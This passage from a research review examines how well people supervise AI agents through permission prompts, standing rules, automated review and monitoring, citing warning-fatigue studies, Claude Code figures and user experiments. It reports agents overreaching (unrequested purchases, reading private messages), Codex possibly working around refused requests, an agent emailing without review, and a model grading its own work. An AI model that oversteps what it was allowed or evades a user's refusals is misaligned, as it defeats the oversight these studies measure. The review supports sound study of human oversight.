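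Akhawe and Felt counted 16.7 million SSL warnings in Chrome, compared with 6.0 million warnings for harmful software and 0.4 million for phishing. SSL warnings were more common mainly because they reached more users. Copies of Chrome that displayed any SSL warnings displayed an average of 3.7 in about five weeks. The corresponding averages were 2.8 for harmful software and 1.9 for phishing. False alarms are therefore a more likely reason for the difference between 70% and 23% than the number of warnings each user saw.

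Repetition still seems to have had some effect. The most common SSL error in Chrome accounted for 56% of these warnings, and users clicked past it 82% of the time. They clicked past warnings about expired certificates, which were less common, 57% of the time. Users dealt with about half of the most common warnings within 1.7 seconds, and about half of the expired-certificate warnings within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue.

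Requiring more clicks did not help much. Firefox users had to get through a second dialog to bypass an SSL warning, and they did so about 85% of the times they opened it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning and then click whatever is needed to carry it out. Better wording and layout can change that decision. After Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

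An agent's confirmation prompt is more like the SSL warning than the phishing warning. A browser shows a phishing warning because it has evidence against a particular site, whereas an agent that asks before every payment does so because the action is a payment, and nearly all of those payments are fine.

### How attention wears off

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person encounters repeatedly, and it can happen without a decision to ignore it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and fell further after that.

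Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for longer. In their first experiment, the researchers tracked participants' eyes as they looked at 260 warnings a day for five days. The average number of points their eyes rested on per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but less so as the week went on.

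The second experiment measured behaviour, because people who look at a warning less may still obey it. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, without knowing that the researchers ran the app store. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, but the share they heeded still fell substantially over the three weeks. It fell much less for warnings whose appearance changed.

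Of these studies, this one is the closest to everyday use of a consumer agent. Someone who gives an agent one or two errands a day might easily see five prompts. The study suggests that they could become habituated within weeks, even without the long series of prompts that a programmer faces.

Attention is also of little use if people don't understand what they read. In 2011, just before installing an app, Android users saw a list of the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

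However, one in five people in the laboratory could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the list. Felt and colleagues argue that these careful users might be enough to protect everyone else if they describe the problem in their reviews of the app. That would work less well for agents. Thousands of people install the same app, but only one traveller sees the prompt for a particular booking, so no other user can catch a wrong date that the traveller misses.

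### Microsoft's prompts in Windows Vista

Microsoft faced a very similar problem with Windows Vista, which asked for confirmation before any change to the system, such as installing a program. Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of the operating system, described the results in *User Account Control* while Microsoft was developing the next version, Windows 7.

Home users with full control of their computers approved 89% of the prompts in the original version of Vista and 91% after its first major update. In a Microsoft laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft was concerned that people were approving prompts out of habit.

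Over the same period, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. Users saw fewer prompts but did not start refusing more of them. The remaining prompts may still have been too frequent for people to read, or most of the remaining requests may have been harmless and users right to approve them. An approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

For Windows 7, Microsoft changed both the number of prompts and their content. When it tested new designs, 83% of participants could say why the prompt had appeared. By default, Windows 7 prompted when a program tried to change the computer but not when the user changed a Windows setting, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC) quick update*. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* explains that standard users could also install updates and pair Bluetooth devices without a prompt. Before the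 release, Microsoft estimated that users would see prompts 29% less often, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

The 29% reduction is in the number of prompts, so it doesn't show that people read the remaining ones more carefully. But the rule behind it is sensible. One Vista user had complained about having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do", and the new default removed many of those prompts. An agent could similarly skip the prompt when the user has just asked for that exact action. If a traveller types "cancel the Hotel Alfama booking" and has only one booking there, asking again adds very little.

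Vista's prompts also helped even when nobody read them. They annoyed customers, which gave software companies a reason to rewrite programs that unnecessarily required full access to the computer. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149. The maker of an agent is under less pressure to reduce the agent's access, because it can stop the complaints by removing the prompt instead.

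### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the rate at 97% and took this as a sign that many people were clicking through by reflex.

Users may well be approving requests without reading them, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and one of those requests is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve the other 999, for a rate of 99.9%. Someone who approved everything without looking would have a rate of 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher.

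At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 of the 1,000 requests. Only one request in this example is dangerous, so at least 29 of the refused commands are harmless. Users may have refused them because they wanted to do the job another way. The dangerous request might be among the 30, or the user might have approved it. Finding out requires knowing which request was dangerous.

The rate also depends on whether the software saves the user's earlier choices. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox saved the user's choice and did not warn again, so it would count one bypass in two warnings, or 50%. Chrome warned every time, so it would count nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behavior.

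Claude Code has this kind of memory, since users can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. Such rules mostly remove requests that the user would have approved anyway. As more people write them, the approval rate for the remaining prompts should fall, yet Anthropic's figure rose. Users may have become less careful between March and August. But newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and many users had moved to auto mode, so the people still answering prompts were not the same group. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the method may also have changed.

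Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that users don't approve whatever Claude shows them, and it fits the idea that they read plans more closely. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still at the screen and thinking about the task.

However, the gap between 3% and 39% exaggerates the difference in attention, because users have many more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A user may reject a safe plan to add a step or choose another approach. If half of all plans needed some change and only one command in a hundred did, a user who read both with equal care would still reject plans far more often. To compare attention fairly, a researcher would have to plant the same kind of error in both and count how many people noticed.

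### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a test of this kind for single commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in an environment built for the test. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

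Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%. With so many testers, chance could have moved the result by only a couple of percentage points. (Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group. If the later group had only 100 people, its result would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, which is still below the early rate.

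Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those two percentages describe different people. If the timing of the command depended on how fast people worked, the later group may have had more careless testers from the start, because someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts in an hour. Some of the decline could then reflect this difference between the groups rather than growing fatigue. But Vance and colleagues found a decline when they followed the same people over time, so fatigue probably explains at least part of it.

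Fatigue over a long session can't explain most of the failures, though. Even early in the session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall share who did not approve it would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Either people lose interest within the first few prompts, as the brain scans by Anderson and colleagues would suggest, or most of the testers never looked closely or did not recognise the danger. Showing fewer prompts would help in the first case but do little in the second.

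If the testers had refused 3% of all prompts at random, the refusal rate in ordinary use, about 32 of them would have stopped the dangerous command by luck. In fact 143 stopped it, so some people did recognise the danger. After 50 prompts, the rate of 5% is not far from the 3% expected by luck. This comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands.

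### How far the result applies

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment when it announced auto mode as the default, and a poor result for human reviewers supported that decision. The outside company recorded the answers, which makes error less likely. But Anthropic decided what to publish, and the announcement doesn't include the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how clear the danger was.

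The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Browser research shows that this can make a large difference. In a 2007 experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of all participants clicked past an SSL warning on a bank's site, but only 36% did among those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role with a made-up account. In a later laboratory study, 80% of participants clicked past a Firefox warning, and nearly half of all participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

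These studies allow a rough upper estimate of how many dangerous commands programmers would catch when working on their own projects. In that later study, 20% of participants heeded the Firefox warning, while in ordinary use 67% of people heeded a similar one, about 3.4 times as many. The two warnings had different wording, so the laboratory setting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If it did, and the same factor applied to Anthropic's testers, the share of dangerous commands caught would rise from 13.6% to about 46%, which is still less than half.

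Other features of the experiment may have made the testers look better than real users. They were professionals who knew somebody was evaluating their work. The command was also meant to be clearly dangerous, while overreach often looks like a sensible next step. A tester who would stop a command to erase a disk might still approve deleting a folder that only appears unused.

The results are hardest to apply to consumers. A person has to know what a command does to recognise that it is dangerous. A payment prompt with a price and a hotel name is much easier to understand, so travellers might catch more than 17% of wrong totals. They would probably do worse with a request to share data, since they can't see what the site will do with it.

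Ordinary users may also be more cautious than programmers. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users on Linux, a system popular with technical users, clicked past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for those on Windows. The pattern did not hold for every type of warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of technical skill.

Consumers are also unlikely to answer 50 prompts in one session. An agent that asked at every possible point in the Lisbon trip would show at most eleven. The early rate of 17% is therefore a better starting point for consumers than the later 5%, but it remains a guess until somebody tests travel bookings or purchases.

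### Prompts that users switch off

Many programmers never see the prompts in the first place, because they have switched them off. As mentioned earlier, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic's other figures, for June 2026, cover people who use Claude Code from the command line, and refer to Bash, the program through which the agent runs typed commands:

- 49.5% of active users had written at least one rule that let certain Bash commands run without a prompt.
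- 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command.

Many of the rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. In practice, the second kind is almost as broad as the first, because an agent can put any instruction into a short Python program and run it.

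It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, and almost half of all users had effectively stopped reviewing commands. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users had effectively stopped. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

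The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once, perhaps for a harmless command they ran every day. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of these users may have run the agent on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it, where bypass mode is a reasonable choice.

Anthropic used these numbers to argue for automated review, but its competitor OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no checks. These users worked at a company that builds agents, so they presumably knew more than most people about the risks.

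Switching prompts off is different from failing to read them, because a user who has written a rule has made a decision, even if a poor one, and can reverse it. But the two often have the same cause. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before testing their own permission system, Conleash. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts stop.

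Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of 16 is consistent with a true share of careful readers from about 7% to 43%. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and more than half of the participants used AI agents daily. The 13 may also include people who only sometimes chose "Always Allow", since that was a possible answer.

The participants acted more cautiously in the study than they reported acting. With an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", they picked "Always Allow" in 13.3% of decisions. A researcher was on a video call with them throughout, which would make most people more careful. They also did only three tasks with that prompt, so they had little time to tire of it.

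The study also suggests that people who choose "Always Allow" don't realise how much they are allowing. Li and colleagues described four situations in which an agent used a standing permission for something the user had not intended. In each case, most participants said they had not expected this to be possible, and the typical participant was extremely concerned. With an ordinary tool permission, someone who chooses "Always Allow" when an agent asks to search a sales folder for price lists also allows it to search every other folder the tool can reach.

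## How do trust and supervision change once an agent stops asking?

The longer programmers use Claude Code, the more often they let it act without their approval, but they also interrupt it more often. They may have moved from approving actions to watching the work, or they may be checking less of it. The published figures fit both explanations, because they measure how often users step in but not how many errors users miss.

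### Trust, reliance and catching errors

Stated trust is how much people say they trust an agent, and reliance is how much they let it do unchecked. Neither measures how well they catch its errors. A traveller who distrusts the agent may still let it book a hotel because they are late for a meeting. Another may trust it completely but read the receipt out of habit and notice that the booking is for the wrong month.

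One programmer told Salerno and colleagues, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Many others seem to combine trust with doubt. In the survey of 115 practitioners, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent did and 62.6% expressed doubt that agents took the actions they claimed to take, so at least a third said both.

How attentive people say they are to permissions also depends on the question. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

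### What experienced Claude Code users do

The best-known figures on reliance come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

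More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

Both comparisons include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February, someone had to average about five a day. The most experienced group therefore consists of very heavy users, who may have been more willing to hand over control from the start.

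The longest turns also grew longer. In late September, one turn in a thousand lasted more than just under 25 minutes, and by early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that heavy users had come to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. But the typical turn still took between 40 and 55 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The length of a turn also doesn't show whether the user was watching it.

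A user who intervenes less often may be just as careful as before if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude classified both the difficulty of these tasks and whether they succeeded, so the measured improvement depends partly on a model's assessment of its own work.

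### Watching more, or checking less?

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when it needs help.

The reasons for interruptions support this only in part, because an interruption can mean that the user spotted a mistake but often means something else. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to users finding the agent slow, stuck or excessive. It attributed 7% to users having received enough help, another 7% to users wanting to take the next step themselves, and 5% to changed requirements.

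A user who stops approving actions also gives up the chance to refuse them, and the interruption rate leaves those refusals out. Suppose a new user answers three prompts in each turn and refuses 3% of them, the refusal rate that Anthropic later reported for Claude Code. About 9% of turns would then include a refusal. If the user also interrupts 5% of turns, independently of the refusals, the user stops the agent in about 13% of turns altogether. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns stops it less often. (The three prompts are invented. With only one per turn, the new user would stop the agent in about 8% of turns, slightly less than the experienced user.)

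The rate per turn can also mislead if experienced users' turns last longer. At 1.8 times the average length of new users' turns, an increase from 5% to 9% would mean that experienced users interrupt as often per minute of work as new users do. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic reports the rise in automatic approval and the rise in interruptions separately, so it is also unclear whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Even among users with 750 sessions of experience, more than half of sessions may still have involved some manual approval, and the additional interruptions could have come mostly from those sessions. The interruption rate in fully auto-approved sessions alone would test the monitoring explanation much better.

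The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the same figures less favourably, with a subheading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is four percentage points, or 80% in relative terms, so whether it is large depends on which measure the reader finds more relevant.

Error detection can be tested directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving reviewers some wrong actions to approve, blocking those actions before they take effect, and recording whether the reviewers notice. For an agent that works without approval, it proposes measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert and then to take competent control. Anthropic's planted-command experiment was a test of the first kind, but it examined people answering prompts. A comparable test of people monitoring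 an agent that works without approval would show whether they catch more errors than people answering prompts do.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against regulations that would require a person to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The planted-command results give that argument some support, but evidence that approval works badly does not show that monitoring works well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

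The study also describes people who turned off the prompts themselves. At the time, the default required approval for each action, so users either approved actions for a while before changing the setting or at least decided to skip that period. Since August 2026, many new users have started under automated review. They have seen fewer of the agent's proposals and may not develop the instincts that Anthropic attributes to its experienced users.

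### Interruptions in public coding projects

The evidence of growing vigilance is less clear in a dataset from outside the companies. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to record their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable over time.

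During the same eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%. People handed over much more of the work without interrupting noticeably more often. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because the interruption rate can stay stable across all users while rising among those who gain experience. These users were also early adopters who let strangers read their sessions, so they may have been unusually careful or unusually relaxed.

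Users did most of their supervision after the agent had finished. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues note that this is far below Anthropic's figure and conclude that users compensate by checking the work themselves.

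Users who often correct an agent can still miss serious errors. Users pushed back on about half of the agent's results, whether they wrote part of the code or left it all to the agent. But when the agent wrote nearly everything, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. The types of project may explain some of this difference, and scanners also flag some harmless code.

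Users also kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that users who left nearly everything to the agent may have kept more because its code suited them better or because they checked it less closely. Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations either.

Users of a consumer agent may not even be able to monitor it. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users of two of the five browser agents it examined could not easily intervene or steer once they had sent a request. Programmers can also test and compare code before they release it, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a traveller has no similar way to test a non-refundable ticket before the agent buys it.

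### Approval out of fatigue

A long record of approvals may reflect indifference or time pressure rather than growing trust. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that they worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish work. A third said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing the agent wrote and only test whether the result worked.

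In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, perhaps only because they were tired. 31.8% said they supervised an agent less once it had proved reliable, which may be a good reason to relax. The two groups can overlap, and people in both would click the same way.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A traveller might approve ten hotel searches in a row, the last six without reading the request. An agent that learns from those clicks might treat them as lasting permission and stop asking before it shares the traveller's dates and email address with a new booking site. The researchers say only that fatigue may explain such approvals, and they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. People probably understate their carelessness, so the true share who have become less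 careful could well exceed a third.

Some practitioners replace approval with other kinds of supervision. Among respondents, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so many probably do all of these at different times, depending on the task.

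When an agent stops asking for permission, the user can also be left unsure whether it still respects an earlier refusal. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or worked around the refusals.

### Regret after delegation

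People seem to judge an agent by each action rather than form a single opinion of it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
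| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When describing what had been confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. Most still considered the text adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without authorisation.

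An agent can follow its instructions and still overreach in the user's eyes. The task was explicitly to draft and send the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to "book a hotel in Lisbon" may expect to see the hotel before the agent pays.

The students wanted far less control over the assignment, even though submitting the wrong version could have hurt their grade. The agent only identified the file, and the student would still submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough.

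The study can't separate those causes. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted another person, and it also received the lowest score for success, so weaker results may have lowered trust. The researchers listed the assignment check as irreversible too, which makes it more likely that trust depended on who took the final step. They acknowledge that isolating the causes would require an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately.

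The students in this study did not become used to the agent, since each had about 45 minutes with it and none had used OpenClaw before. After fifty well-written emails, they might stop wanting a preview, just as some of the programmers stopped reading permission requests. The ratings also don't measure whether the students would have found a mistake if they had seen the email.

### Supervision on manipulative websites

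*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* comes closer to testing whether supervisors catch problems. Its 22 participants faced 16 kinds of manipulative design on shopping and other websites. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. Participants let the recording play to approve what the agent was doing, or skipped the task if they disagreed.

According to the paper, supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own table shows improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation whether or not they were supervising, and in the remaining two, people did worse when supervising. Each task had only about 11 people per condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points, and chance could easily have produced several of the ten improvements.

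Operator may also deserve much of the credit. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, people watching those 11 tasks only had to let a good decision stand. The other five give a better idea of what supervisors contributed:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
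|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Misleading question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

On average, people avoided about 33% of these manipulations when working alone and 54% when supervising an agent that stops to ask, so they still accepted nearly half under supervision.

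Supervisors also avoided more manipulation, even though they said they had noticed none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This kept them safe in the experiment, where they had no task of their own to finish. At home, someone who needs a hotel room would have to let the agent continue or book it themselves.

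Participants in the study looked at the product the agent had picked and ignored the alternatives. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised only on returning to the page that the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

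A supervisor who follows an agent closely can still miss an error of omission. A traveller watching an agent fill in a hotel booking might notice a wrong date but overlook a better and cheaper hotel two lines further down. A final confirmation that shows only the chosen hotel wouldn't reveal the better one either.

### What people want to approve, and what they do

People who have tried agents say consistently that they want to approve important actions. The students in the OpenClaw study rated this statement 4.60 out of 5 on average. Asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. In a screening survey of 64 students, 6% preferred to delegate fully, 42% were comfortable sharing control, and 33% wanted mostly manual control.

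Participants in the study of manipulative websites were happy to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings, but they wanted to make financial decisions themselves. One didn't want the agent to shop at all "because it's my money". Participants also disliked it when Operator chose between several suitable products without consulting them, even though it asked before placing the order, so a single payment prompt would not satisfy someone who wants to choose the product.

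These are small groups of students, volunteers and people recruited through social media. They give some idea of which actions people care about, but don't show what share of the public would insist on approving a purchase. Most were also new to agents. Shome and colleagues found that Operator and Manus acted as if users already trusted them before establishing any credibility, so some of the caution may reflect a poor first impression.

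People's actions often differ from what they say. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When they could set rules in advance, they set most of them to "ask", but they then approved most of the overreaching requests.

Wanting to be asked is therefore poor evidence that someone will check the request. The wish may still be reasonable, because a prompt lets people check when something looks odd or the amount is large. In the study of manipulative websites, participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as an order. But they were on a video call with a researcher, and each supervised only eight tasks.

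## Which designs ask less without losing control?

In published experiments, people approved fewer harmful actions when the approval screen showed more information, but they took longer to decide. Rules that users set in advance reduced the number of prompts but allowed more overreach. The experiments are small, with 12 to 113 participants, and most used simulated or recorded agents. In several, the researchers tested their own interface.

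### One simulated day, supervised in three ways

The 113-person experiment mentioned earlier comes closest to everyday consumer use. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Americans who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions as it tidied an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan had no sponsor.

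One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

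| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setup |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Standing rules may not save time compared with approving every action, since the estimates range from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

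Yan assigned the first participants at random and later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only. Among the first participants, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was larger, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had set rules.

The rules protected people poorly because most rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests they saw. Another 15 cases of overreach ran automatically under "allow" rules, so a person had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

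People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of overreaching requests, compared with 67% in the standing-rules group. Part of this gap may arise because people who chose "never" for private information did not see those requests, and those who did see them were probably more permissive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach in the standing-rules group went ahead, even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked in the total. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already taken precautions. Yan's data can't confirm this, but participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

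Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, and a user who approves $12 travel insurance may simply want the insurance. The most harmless overreach was phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% allowed under approval of every action. Without the phone call, the approval rates for overreach fall to 32% with approval of every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules, so the pattern doesn't depend on that case. Participants also approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

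Firmer rules would have helped in at least one category, reading private information. Both actions in it were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without stopping useful work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. If all 35 had, standing rules would have blocked 54% of overreach, about as much as automated review, and each person would have answered 1.3 fewer prompts on average. Participants could not have known this when they set the rule, because they had not seen the day's actions.

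The automated-review group provides a partial test of whether fewer, more important prompts make people more attentive. Overreach accounted for seven of this group's ten prompts, compared with seven of 18 for people asked to approve everything. The group refused overreach slightly less often, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Removing eight harmless prompts therefore saved about 22 seconds without a clear loss of protection, but it did not make people more careful. The gain in attention might appear only after weeks of use, since a session of about 11 minutes causes little fatigue. Yan's reviewing model also referred every case of overreach to the user, which a real one would not always do.

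### Why the coding testers refused so much less

Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions when asked to approve every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both groups were paid, so payment doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's testers should have refused more often, since a clearly dangerous command is more alarming than a lounge pass.

One likely reason is that commands are harder to understand than plain requests such as "Read your private messages". Another is that problems appeared more often in Yan's experiment. Participants there saw overreach in more than a third of their prompts and were regularly reminded that the assistant might go too far, while each coding tester saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers presumably also had coding work to do, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise.

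Yan's participants had also received something close to a warning. Before the day began, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, five of which described unrequested actions, such as buying an optional add-on or looking through financial accounts. The questions covered six of the seven cases of overreach, all except the phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. That call was also the most harmless of the seven, so this is at best weak evidence that the questions put participants on guard.

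Consumers at home would benefit from plain language, but they would get no such preparation and would see overreach far less often, so they would probably refuse less than 60% of it. A study could estimate the rate better by placing a single unrequested purchase late in a week of ordinary errands, without asking participants about such purchases beforehand.

### Narrower permissions

The categories in Yan's experiment were broad, and people may be more willing to commit to a narrow rule. Li and colleagues designed Conleash so that users can permanently allow an action within limits. When an agent asks to search for a file, the user can allow searches in only one folder. When it asks to email an attachment, the user can restrict both the files and the recipients. Conleash asks again if a later request goes beyond those limits.

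In three tasks with Conleash, the 16 participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with the 13.3% mentioned earlier for an ordinary permission prompt. Permissions they had already given covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions ran without a new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

In Yan's experiment, by contrast, only 26 of 140 rules settled a decision in advance. A concrete request may make it easier to decide what to allow, and a narrow permission limits the harm if the decision is wrong. But the two figures measure different things, and Conleash's participants had more experience with agents.

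They also wrote 48 rules of their own in ordinary language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). Conleash enforced 45 of them. The other three were too vague for it to interpret, including "don't touch my photos", which most people would consider clear.

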